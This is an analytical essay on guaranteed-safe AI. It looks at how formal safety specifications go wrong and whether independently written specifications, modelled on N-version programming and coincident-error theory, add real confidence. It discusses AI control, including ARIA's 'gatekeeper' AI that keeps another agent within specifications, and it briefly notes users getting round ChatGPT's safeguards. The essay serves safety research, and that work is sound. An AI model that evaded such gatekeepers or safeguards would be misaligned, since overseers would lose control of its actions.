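# Independently written safety specifications as grounds for confidence in guaranteed-safe AI

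## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask us to trust?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, named the family and set out its common design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They start from a weakness of testing, which is that failing to find unsafe behaviour does not show that there is none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet a stricter standard, and the paper argues that comparably dangerous AI systems should too.

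The design has three parts. The *world model* formally describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically, in the vocabulary of the world model, which behaviours or effects of the system are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

### What a proof covers

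The verifier takes three inputs: the AI system $A$, the world model $M$ and the specification $\varphi$. In the strongest case it proves that every course of events that $M$ allows, with $A$ acting in it, satisfies $\varphi$. A weaker but still useful result is a bound,

$$P_M(A \text{ violates } \varphi) \le \delta,$$

where the subscript matters: the probability is one that the world model assigns.

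The verifier itself needs little trust. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is easy, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching. (They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and they count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.)

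The world model requires much more trust. The paper discounts the guarantee to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy with a proof over $n$ steps should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a million per step and 100,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. An assessor who can quantify the model's errors can therefore account for them in the guarantee.

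That calculation bounds the chance that the system violates the specification as written, but it doesn't account for the chance that the specification is wrong. No verifier can determine whether the specification is right, because what people intended is not among the inputs. A verifier can detect some defects, such as a specification that contradicts itself so that no system could satisfy it. But it can't distinguish a consistent specification that permits something terrible from a good one. Adding people's intentions as a fourth input would require writing them down formally, which would produce another specification that could also be wrong.

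### How a specification goes wrong

Authors often write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. A formula in such a language is true or false of a *run*, meaning one complete history of the system and its surroundings. Three operators are enough to read most simple examples:

- "Always p" is true if p holds at every moment from now on.
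- "Eventually within 2 seconds p" is true if p holds at some moment in the next 2 seconds. One moment is enough.
- "p until q" is true if q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

Probabilistic versions of temporal logic let an author set probability thresholds. In PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Dalrymple and colleagues mention, an author can require that a vehicle stop within 2 seconds with probability at least 0.9999.

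In an invented example, an AI system drives a vehicle around a warehouse, and the safety team wants it to stop for people. A first attempt at a specification might be: *always, if a person is in the path, then eventually within 2 seconds the vehicle is stationary.* This formula has a serious error that is easy to miss. "Eventually" requires only a single stationary moment, so a vehicle that halts for an instant every two seconds and rolls forward in between could hit the person while satisfying the formula, and a verifier would correctly certify it.

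This is an *authoring error*, a mismatch between what the people responsible intended and what they wrote in the specification. The warehouse error is a *gap*, an unsafe behaviour that a specification permits by mistake.

Suppose the team notices and tries again: *always, if a person is in the path, then within 2 seconds the vehicle becomes stationary and stays stationary until the path is clear.* This rules out the creeping vehicle but introduces a new mistake, because "until" in its standard form requires the path to become clear at some point. If the person sits down and never moves, a vehicle that waits motionless forever violates the specification. This is an *over-restriction*, a safe behaviour that a specification forbids by mistake. Logicians have a "weak until" that drops the requirement. Even so, neither formula forbids hitting someone during the first two seconds.

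Engineers notice over-restrictions in a specification more easily than gaps. They tend to discover an over-restriction when the verifier rejects a system they have good reason to think is fine, and they look for the cause. With a gap, the verification succeeds, and the first evidence of trouble may be an accident.

### Who writes the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would bring if carried out successfully.

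| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Natural-language text, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties that are relatively easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components that tie human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Compositional specifications that AI synthesises and people audit part by part |
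| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

At levels 3 and 6, people write the specification by hand, so any authoring error is made by a person. At level 5, an AI system drafts it and people audit every part, so an error gets in only if the AI makes it and the auditors miss it. At level 4, a neural component may also attach a word such as "person" to the wrong physical states, even when the logic around it is faultless.

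Level 3 is ordinary engineering, since control engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance, for keeping a drone inside a safe region, or for medical device software. For a self-driving car, the paper proposes something more elaborate, a "rulebook" of ordered rules that may each use a different formalism, plus a smaller core specification for situations the designers did not model.

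Safety specifications become difficult to write in open-ended settings, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose we want a chatbot never to give "harmful" advice. Whether advice harms anyone depends on facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about edge cases. A measurable proxy may match our judgements of harm in normal situations but diverge from them once a capable system optimises against it. Partly because of such difficulties, the paper suggests that using several specifications at once may be desirable.

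### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, has put £59m into an attempt to build this kind of system. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed specifications. He wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. One of the three technical areas explicitly aimed to rebut the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. It would do this by building a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use to write models and specifications of their own fields. Teams of humans would have to audit the mathematical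 models, since these were to be the "root of trust" for everything else.

ARIA changed its plan in November 2025. It had meant to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities that the gatekeeper needed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He now expected many of the capabilities needed for the gatekeeper to arrive by default, so ARIA stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed and widened its work on tools instead. ARIA later turned the applications strand towards cybersecurity as well because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available.

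Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann moves the £18m once earmarked for machine learning into tooling and concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Ammann also writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans therefore need to audit carefully. This seems right, because if machines can find proofs easily and a small checker can confirm them, the remaining risk lies in whatever the checker takes as given. The programme therefore funds work on interfaces that help people draft specifications and that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

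ARIA now also backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Through a rolling call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA is seeking security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A central red team will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds despite a sound proof, the fault lies in the specification, the threat model or some other assumption.

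### Can anyone specify safety?

Critics doubt that the 2024 paper's larger ambitions are achievable given this problem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues from what formal verification has achieved so far. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but their guarantee covered only the internal correctness of the programs, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only around 20% of the failure risk to software, so even a perfect software proof would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

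Much of Dickson's case concerns world models and the data to run them, but two of his points are about specifications. The first is that some harms are hard to define. A genuine photograph can badly mislead people out of context, so a rule against misinformation cannot simply forbid falsehoods. The developer also cannot know in advance whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a political speech or a private email, and so does not know whose beliefs the specification should protect. The second is that AI is likely to help with proving theorems, but there is much less evidence that it will help with the earlier work of modelling and specification. Dickson was writing in August 2024, and AI systems have improved enormously since, which weakens any forecast about what they can draft. Those improvements affect the first point much less, since a more capable AI would still need to know what the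 people concerned would count as harm.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds draws on his background in software testing; he maintained Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use. He distinguishes four layers: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. The gap between each layer and the next is a substantial difficulty for every formal method. He argues that the three-part design hasn't solved the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather see the effort go directly into working out what could go wrong. He supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio, but objects to over-claiming.

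One reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do or optimise, so the difficulty is not peculiar to theirs. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, and a bad specification undermines a proposal that promises a guarantee more than one that promises a modest reduction in risk.

Their better reply is that a specification need not capture harm in general. Specification writers can choose conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, deliberately ruling out some safe behaviour to avoid gaps. They can also specify the whole system rather than its parts. For example, they can formalise the requirement that a car does not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can formalise what it is to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Some useful targets are already simple, such as a machine that nobody can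 log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make listed pathogens.

In the DNA case, the two sides are arguing about different versions of the proposal, and the paper contains both. One of its worked examples is a screening agent that must verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson had this broad version in view when he argued that proving an arbitrary sequence harmless would take a simulation of the whole human body over years. A comment printed with his post objects that nobody proposed this, since the paper described synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Dickson's argument is strong against the broad version but hardly affects this narrow one, where the specification can be a list.

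Some advocates of the approach have since gone further and given up the chatbot case, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. They defend the method for fields with a settled scientific understanding, where specification writers can say which states a system must never enter. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is consistent with this narrower aim, whatever its official reasons. On present evidence, the critics are right about open-ended harm, but many valuable properties can be expressed in a formal language, as the defenders say. The warehouse vehicle is one such case, yet the people who wrote its specification still got it wrong twice.

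### The specification in a safety case

In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, developers write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs either its own evidence or an explicit assumption that an assessor can challenge.

For a guaranteed-safe AI system, the smaller claims would include at least four: the proof is valid, the proof is about the system actually running, the world model covers what can happen, and the specification permits only what its authors meant to permit. The proof checker supplies the evidence for the first. Inspecting the hardware and software can support the second, and experiments and run-time monitoring can support the third. The usual evidence for the fourth is that competent people wrote the specification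 and other competent people read it.

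## How would independent authors add confidence?

A reviewer who reads a finished specification sees what its author thought of, but has to notice any omissions unaided. In *author redundancy*, two or more teams specify the same safety intent without seeing each other's work, and someone then compares or combines the results. The hope is that Team B will get right what Team A got wrong, so that only a *shared error*, one that appears in both specifications, can get through.

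### The argument in premises

For two teams, the argument runs as follows:

1. Team A and Team B separately formalise the same safety intent.
2. For any given unsafe behaviour, each team has only a small probability of writing a specification that permits it.
3. The teams' errors are nearly independent: if Team A has permitted the behaviour by mistake, this hardly changes the probability that Team B has permitted it too.
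4. Comparing or combining the two specifications exposes or neutralises the errors that only one team made.
5. Therefore the probability that the behaviour is still permitted at the end is close to the product of the two teams' individual probabilities.

Suppose two teams each write a specification that should rule out 500 unsafe behaviours, and each team has a 1 in 100 chance of missing any given one. Each specification then has five gaps on average. If the teams' errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given behaviour is 1 in 10,000, so the specifications share 0.05 gaps on average.

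The multiplication depends on premise 3. Whatever the teams are like, it is always true that

$$P(\text{both permit it}) = P(A \text{ permits it}) \times P(B \text{ permits it} \mid A \text{ permits it}),$$

and independence is what allows us to replace the last factor with Team B's ordinary 1 in 100. If Team A tends to slip on behaviours that are hard for everybody, the last factor might be 1 in 5. The two teams then share one gap on average, which is better than five but twenty times worse than the product suggests.

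Separate working does not establish independence. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, draws this distinction for computer programs. It is one thing to assume that separate developers will make different mistakes, and a much stronger thing to assume that their programs will fail independently. (Experiments on programs have gone badly for the stronger assumption.)

Premise 4 is easier to overlook, and it matters about as much. Let $p$ be each team's probability of permitting the behaviour, and let $m$ be the fraction of one-team errors that the comparison misses. With independent errors, the behaviour is still permitted at the end with probability

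$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,m.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100 and a comparison that misses one such error in ten, this comes to about 1 in 480, even though the teams are perfectly independent. To stay within twice the product, the comparison can miss only about one error in 200. The added confidence therefore depends heavily on how well people compare the two specifications.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than electronic computers. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) traces it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended that separate, independent "computers" carry out the same computation, preferably by different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that if two differently arranged calculations agreed, we could be quite sure of their accuracy.

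Avizienis and Liming Chen turned this into a method for software at UCLA in the 1970s, under the name *N-version programming*. They defined it as "the independent generation of N ≥ 2 functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification". Different people write each version, because a copy would contain the same bugs. The programs run side by side, and a decision algorithm looks for a consensus among their outputs. Their "fundamental conjecture" was that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults. This is weaker than premise 3, because the probability could fall greatly and still be higher than the product.

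Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI so that the guarantee can refer to a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. They expect AI systems to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them, and generating cases where two candidates differ. They also note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, and the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is at most $1/n^2$. But they are discussing components of a running system, such as the lidar and camera a vehicle uses to detect objects, or several models that screen for malicious inputs. The main text of the paper does not apply this reasoning to the people who write specifications, or propose that separate teams write them.

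The closest precedent is a short passage in Avizienis's article. He suggests writing two specifications independently, in two formal languages, and testing them by comparison, which "should increase the dependability of specifications beyond the present limits". By then, researchers had tried deriving three specifications together in one effort and two independently in separate efforts. However, Avizienis does not quantify the increase, and he wanted the specifications mainly as starting points for programmers. A brief search found no published work that multiplies specification authors' error probabilities, so the numbered argument above is a reconstruction.

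### Two specifications for one battery

An invented example helps to show what two specifications are good for. An AI system controls a large battery on an electricity grid. The safety intent is that the battery must stop charging within 2 seconds of an alarm and stay stopped until an operator clears it. Two teams write this down separately. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}_{\le 2}$ for "eventually within 2 seconds" and $\mathbf{W}$ for the weak "until", they produce:

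$$\varphi_A = \mathbf{G}\,(\textit{alarm} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 2}\, \neg\textit{charging})$$

$$\varphi_B = \mathbf{G}\,(\textit{alarm} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 2}\,(\neg\textit{charging}\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{clear}))$$

Team A left out "stay stopped", so a momentary pause satisfies its formula, as it did for the creeping warehouse vehicle. Team B included the requirement. Neither team considered that the cable from the sensor could break. If it does, *alarm* never becomes true, and both formulas allow the battery to keep charging during a fire.

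The formulas also differ in a way that neither team is likely to have noticed. Suppose the operator clears the alarm after one second, while the battery is still charging. Team A's formula still requires the battery to stop, but Team B's doesn't, because the operator cleared the alarm before the battery would have had to stop. The sentence both teams started from doesn't settle which formula is right.

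There are at least three things one can do with this pair.

#### Require the system to satisfy both

The simplest approach is to give the verifier the conjunction $\varphi_A \wedge \varphi_B$. A run is then acceptable only if both specifications permit it, so an unsafe run gets through only if it falls in a gap in both. For gaps, premise 4 then follows logically, because the conjunction neutralises the error even if nobody notices it. In the battery example, Team B's formula rules out the resumed charging despite Team A's omission.

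Bishop describes a close analogue, a "fail-safe pair" of programs, which shutdown systems often use. If the programs disagree, the system takes the safe action, so the pair is unsafe only if both programs are faulty. By this reasoning, if 90% of versions are fault-free, 99% of pairs are safe. But Bishop warns that assessors might not accept this kind of probabilistic argument for safety-related software.

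The drawback of the conjunction is that it forbids a safe behaviour if *either* team does, so over-restrictions accumulate. Suppose there are also 500 safe behaviours and each team wrongly forbids any given one with probability 1 in 100. Each team forbids five on average, and the conjunction forbids about ten. In the battery example, the controller has to stop charging even when the operator has already cleared the alarm, which is probably a tolerable nuisance.

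A more serious problem arises when no controller can satisfy both specifications. Team A might also have read the grid operator's rules and required the battery to begin absorbing surplus power within 10 seconds of a request, to protect the lines from overload. If an alarm goes uncleared while such a request is pending, no controller can obey both teams. The conjunction is still satisfiable, since some runs contain no alarm, but the controller cannot determine whether an alarm occurs, so the verifier will have to reject every design. Two specifications can also contradict each other outright, so that no run satisfies both. Finding either kind of conflict before the battery is built is useful, but repairing it can be dangerous. A team under pressure to obtain a proof may weaken whichever clause is preventing one, and that clause may be the one that closed a gap.

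When the verifier bounds the probability of a violation instead of proving perfect compliance, the bounds add. If the system violates $\varphi_A$ with probability at most $\delta_A$ and $\varphi_B$ with probability at most $\delta_B$, it violates the conjunction with probability at most $\delta_A + \delta_B$. The two formulas must also refer to the same things. If one team writes about current and the other about the position of a switch, someone must write a translation between them, which can contain errors.

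#### Compare them and write one

The second use of the pair is to find mistakes. Someone searches for runs that one specification permits and the other forbids, asks the people responsible which verdict they intended, and corrects the text. For formulas like these over a finite model, a standard model checker can produce such a run or prove that none exists. A single discrepancy may produce an enormous number of runs, though. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could help by finding a few that a person can understand.

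In the battery example, comparison exposes both disagreements. The teams resolve the first quickly, because everyone agrees that the battery must stay stopped. The second concerns the operator who clears the alarm after one second, and the teams may find that nobody had decided what should happen in that case. Comparison can thus remove an over-restriction that the conjunction would have kept. But people must understand the disagreement and resolve it correctly, so the miss rate $m$ now includes cases where Team A persuades Team B to drop a correct clause.

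A similar approach has worked on a small scale in software. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes using AI assistance to build five versions of a drawing application from one shared specification. When a user dragged a colour's saturation to zero, two versions reset its hue to zero and two preserved it, so in the first pair a green came back as a red. The specification did not cover this case. Hickey found the problem within the first hour of testing that part of the application by hand, and reports that most such omissions surfaced as soon as a second version existed. This is one developer's account of one project, and it includes no count of the omissions that all five versions handled in the same wrong way. But it suggests that even one extra attempt can reveal choices that somebody made unknowingly. Applying this to specifications is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since a formal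 specification is one interpretation of an intent, much as a program is one interpretation of a specification.

Halting work when two implementations disagree avoids the mistake of trusting a wrong majority, but correlated errors remain a problem. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a circuit-design tool with two implementations, which halts if their outputs differ by even one byte. According to the paper, the classical objection about correlated errors does not apply, because it concerned *voting* among versions and the tool does not use voting. However, two implementations that are wrong in the same way produce no disagreement, as the paper acknowledges, and how often this happens depends on how correlated their errors are. RENESIS has further checks for such cases, including a simulation of every finished circuit against the design it came from. A safety specification has no original of that kind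 to be checked against.

#### Vote, or assign weights

With three or more teams it is possible to vote, and to accept a run if most of the specifications permit it. (With two teams, as Avizienis notes of programs, one can detect a disagreement but not find a consensus.) The result is itself a specification. For three teams it is

$$(\varphi_A \wedge \varphi_B) \vee (\varphi_A \wedge \varphi_C) \vee (\varphi_B \wedge \varphi_C).$$

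A majority vote guards against both permitting unsafe runs and forbidding safe ones, while requiring a run to satisfy every specification guards only against the first error. If three independent teams each err with probability 1 in 100, a majority wrongly permits an unsafe run about 3 times in 10,000 and wrongly forbids a safe one equally often. Requiring all three specifications lowers the chance of permitting an unsafe run to 1 in a million but raises the chance of forbidding a safe one to about 3 in 100. The vote might be the better choice for a system in which wrongly stopping is as dangerous as wrongly continuing.

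For most safety specifications, however, voting seems to me a poor fit. If a Team C in the battery example also forgot "stay stopped", the vote would be two to one in favour of letting the battery resume charging, and the only team that got it right would lose. Author redundancy is supposed to reveal hazards that one careful team notices and the others miss, but a majority rule discards them.

A more general difficulty is that two specifications can be wrong for different reasons and still give the same result. When programs vote on a number, two that are wrong for different reasons will often give different wrong numbers, and Avizienis hoped that diversity would have this effect even where the underlying faults were related. But a specification only classifies a run as permitted or forbidden. If Team A forgot a clause and Team C misplaced a bracket, both specifications can still permit the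 same dangerous run.

Weights are a more flexible version of the same idea, and they correspond to the distribution over specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues allow. Suppose an assessor gives Team A's specification a 60% chance of being the right one and Team B's 40%. Resumed charging is then acceptable with probability 0.6, and a rule that requires at least 0.95 forbids it. As the threshold approaches 1, the rule becomes the conjunction. The method can represent uncertainty about which specification is right, but it gives no weight to a requirement that neither contains.

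The table sets the three uses side by side for the original two teams.

| Run | Team A | Team B | Satisfy both | Compare and reconcile | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery stops, then resumes charging before the operator clears the alarm | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Shows a disagreement | Tie |
| Operator clears the alarm after one second; battery never stops | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Shows a disagreement | Tie |
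| Alarm line is dead; battery charges through a fire | Permits | Permits | Permits | Shows nothing | Permits |

Combining the first two uses is probably best for safety. The teams compare their specifications, correct what they can agree on, and require the system to satisfy both wherever doubt remains. No way of combining the two specifications helps with the dead alarm line. An assessor can conclude from their agreement there only that neither team wrote the missing requirement.

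### What the teams share

In N-version programming, independent teams write programs from the same written specification, and a vote determines the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this classic design and revisits it with AI agents as the programmers. Avizienis calls the common specification the "hard core" of the approach. It has to be complete and unambiguous, because an omission or ambiguity can lead otherwise independent programmers to make related faults. In most of the early experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification was indeed the main cause of the faults that versions shared.

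Author redundancy tries to remove this weakness by having separate teams each write a specification. The teams still share an intent and the sources that convey it, such as a hazard analysis, the relevant regulations, reports of past accidents, and the engineers they can question. They have more room to differ, which helps find errors but also makes disagreements harder to resolve. Developers can often tell which of two conflicting programs is wrong by checking the specification, but when two specifications conflict, somebody has to decide what was meant.

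Bishop is doubtful about using diverse specifications routinely in software development, partly because they might turn out not to be equivalent. That is a real hazard for a programmer who needs a fixed target, but it is useful evidence for an assessor who wants to know whether the safety intent has been captured. A mismatch need not be an authoring error. If the grid operator told Team A that availability came first and the fire service told Team B the opposite, each team may have formalised its instructions perfectly, and premise 1 was false from the start.

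It is also hard to keep the teams from sharing a text. In one NASA experiment that Bishop describes, the teams had a written specification and still sent the coordinator an average of 150 questions each. Teams given only an intent may well ask more. In N-version projects, the coordinator replies either to the team that asked or to all the teams. Replying to all of them keeps them working on the same problem, but the reply then becomes a piece of shared specification, including any mistakes in it.

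Some sharing leaves no room for disagreement. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports on a satellite catalogue that two supposedly separate paths were meant to check. Both paths imported the same constants, so no input could have made them disagree about the meaning of a status code. The paper contrasts this with multiversion programming, where programmers can at least interpret the shared specification differently. In guaranteed-safe AI, a shared world model could have the same effect as those constants, because a specification has to use its vocabulary. If both battery teams receive a world model in which the alarm line always works, neither can write the missing requirement for when it fails.

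## Why would separate teams make the same mistake?

Suppose the two battery teams shared only the safety intent, with no common world model or advisers and no contact with each other. They would still tend to leave the same gaps, because some requirements are harder to think of than others. For example, nearly everyone who writes down when a battery must stop charging will mention the alarm, but far fewer will ask what happens if the alarm's cable breaks.

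This is enough to produce the one shared gap in the earlier example of 500 unsafe behaviours. Suppose every competent team rules out 475 of them and misses each of the other 25 with probability 1 in 5. On average, each team still leaves five gaps and two teams share one, even though neither has influenced the other.

### Difficulty and coincident errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a theorem about computer programs. They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might have written for the job, and ask what proportion of those programs would fail on each input. Later writers call this proportion, as a function of the input, the *difficulty function*. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft flight software,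 where landing in severe wind-shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions.

The derivation is short, and we can restate it for people who write specifications. Let $x$ be a situation, and let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen author's specification mishandles it. Let $Q(x)$ be the demand profile, which gives the probability that the system meets situation $x$ in use. For a situation drawn from this profile, one author errs with probability

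$$P(A \text{ errs}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x) = E[\theta].$$

Now choose two authors separately. In any *given* situation $x$, one author's error tells us nothing about the other's, so both err with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over situations gives

$$P(\text{both err}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the product in premise 3 of the assurance argument. The second is the variance of difficulty across situations, which is positive unless every situation that can occur is equally hard. Except in that unlikely case, two authors who never communicate will err together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

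The derivation can assume independence and still arrive at dependence because the independence holds only when we know which situation we are in. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 we would expect if they were independent.

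Skilled authors therefore don't necessarily make independent errors. If authors almost never erred except in a few situations that one in ten of them mishandled, their specifications would be very good, but their errors would be strongly dependent. Errors would be perfectly independent if every author mishandled every situation with probability 0.3, though the specifications would be terrible. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unlikely that all situations would be equally difficult in most applications, and measurements on programs support this. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, for example, reports 429 coincident failures among 48 AI-written programs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

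### A worked example

Suppose that 99% of the situations a system meets are easy, with $\theta = 0.001$, and the other 1% are hard, with $\theta = 0.5$. One author errs with probability

$$E[\theta] = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00599,$$

or about 0.6% of the time. Two authors err together with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.0025,$$

or 0.25% of the time. Independence would have given $0.00599^2$, about 0.0036%, so the true figure is roughly 70 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the hard situations.

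Learning that Team A made an error raises the chance that the situation is a hard one from 1% to about 83%, because hard situations produce most of the errors. Team B's probability of erring therefore rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

Adding more authors makes the discrepancy much worse:

| Authors | All of them err | Independence predicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 167 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 28,000 | 70 |
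| 3 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 4.7 million | 5,800 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 780 million | 490,000 |

If errors were independent, each additional author would divide the probability of a shared error by 167, but here each author after the second only halves it. Once two authors have missed a situation, it is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the next author has an even chance of missing it too. Getting the probability below one in a million would therefore take 14 authors, whereas three would be enough if errors were independent.

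The same thing happens with any difficulty function that varies. If $n$ authors have all erred, the next one errs with probability $E[\theta^{n+1}]/E[\theta^n]$. This probability never falls as $n$ grows, and it approaches the difficulty of the hardest situations. If some situations have $\theta = 1$, every author gets them wrong, so adding authors doesn't help. A broken alarm cable is one such situation if the shared world model leaves it out.

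Better authors do not necessarily make fewer shared errors either. Suppose training removes every error in the easy situations and changes nothing in the hard ones. Each author's error rate drops from 0.6% to 0.5%, but two authors still err together 0.25% of the time, and the rate predicted by assuming independence is now too low by a factor of 100 instead of 70. But halving each author's error rate in the hard situations cuts the shared errors to a quarter.

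All of this assumes that the system must satisfy every specification, so that a gap survives only if every author left it. A majority vote does much worse in this example. In a hard situation each author is as likely to be wrong as right, so the majority is wrong half the time, however many voters there are. Voting therefore can't bring the error rate below 0.5%, compared with 0.6% for a single author. Eckhardt and Lee, who were studying votes, also describe a case in which 60% of the population errs on some inputs, and adding versions makes the system less reliable than a single program.

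Eckhardt and Lee's main numerical illustration is less extreme. No more than a tenth of the programmers err on any input, and nobody errs on about 99% of inputs. Voting among five versions reduces the failure probability by a factor of about a hundred, but it would fall by a factor of more than a hundred thousand if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulty of the inputs because there was hardly any data to estimate it from, so the figures show only how large the error from assuming independence could be. The hundredfold reduction also shows that redundancy can be well worth having when independence is false.

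These are averages over the authors one might have hired. A particular pair of specifications may have no gap in common without refuting the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses don't show that a coin is biased. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress in *Modelling software design diversity* that the model can guide a decision about whether to use several versions, but somebody still has to evaluate the versions that the teams actually produce.

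### Authors who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both authors from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the teams to use different methods, which may make different situations hard. Authors who use method A have difficulty function $\theta_A$, and authors who use method B have $\theta_B$. By the same steps as before,

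$$P(\text{both err}) = E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance has replaced the variance, and a covariance can be negative. In theory, then, two teams could do *better* than independence.

For this to happen, situations that are harder than usual for teams using method A must tend to be easier than usual for teams using method B. Suppose Team A lists the states that the battery must never enter, while Team B writes out timelines and formalises them. Team A, thinking about states, may find it easy to forbid charging above a certain temperature but overlook a rule about order, such as staying stopped until the operator clears the alarm. Team B, thinking about sequences, will probably get the order right but may forget a dangerous state that none of its timelines includes.

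Suppose each author's error rate is still 0.599%, but 1% of situations are hard for method A, a different 1% are hard for method B, and the rest are easy for both. The probability that both authors err in the same situation is then about 0.0011%, less than a third of what it would be if their errors were independent.

However, the advantage is easily lost. In this example the covariance is negative only if fewer than 1 in 100 of the situations that are hard for method A are also hard for method B. With an overlap of 1 in 10, the authors err together about seven times as often as independence predicts. That is still nearly ten times less often than two authors who use the same method, but an assessor who multiplied the error rates would be far too optimistic.

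We have good reason to expect specification authors to make some of the same mistakes. A method can make a rule about timing easier to express, but the broken cable is hard because nobody thought of it. Neither a list of states nor a set of timelines prompts an author to ask whether the alarm signal can be trusted. The covariance will be negative only if most of the difficulty comes from the methods, and omissions of this kind come largely from the situation.

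Littlewood and colleagues are similarly cautious about programs. They saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and the one negative correlation they report comes from what they call a rather contrived experiment. They also point out that a very different method can still be a bad choice. If programmers using method B make many more errors than those using method A, a mixed pair may do worse than two programmers who both use method A.

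### Do the assumptions hold for specifications?

The algebra is not specific to programs. Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware that Hughes published in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's work. Hughes considered components such as the two pumps of an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Applying the model to teams that write safety specifications is still an inference, and each assumption needs checking.

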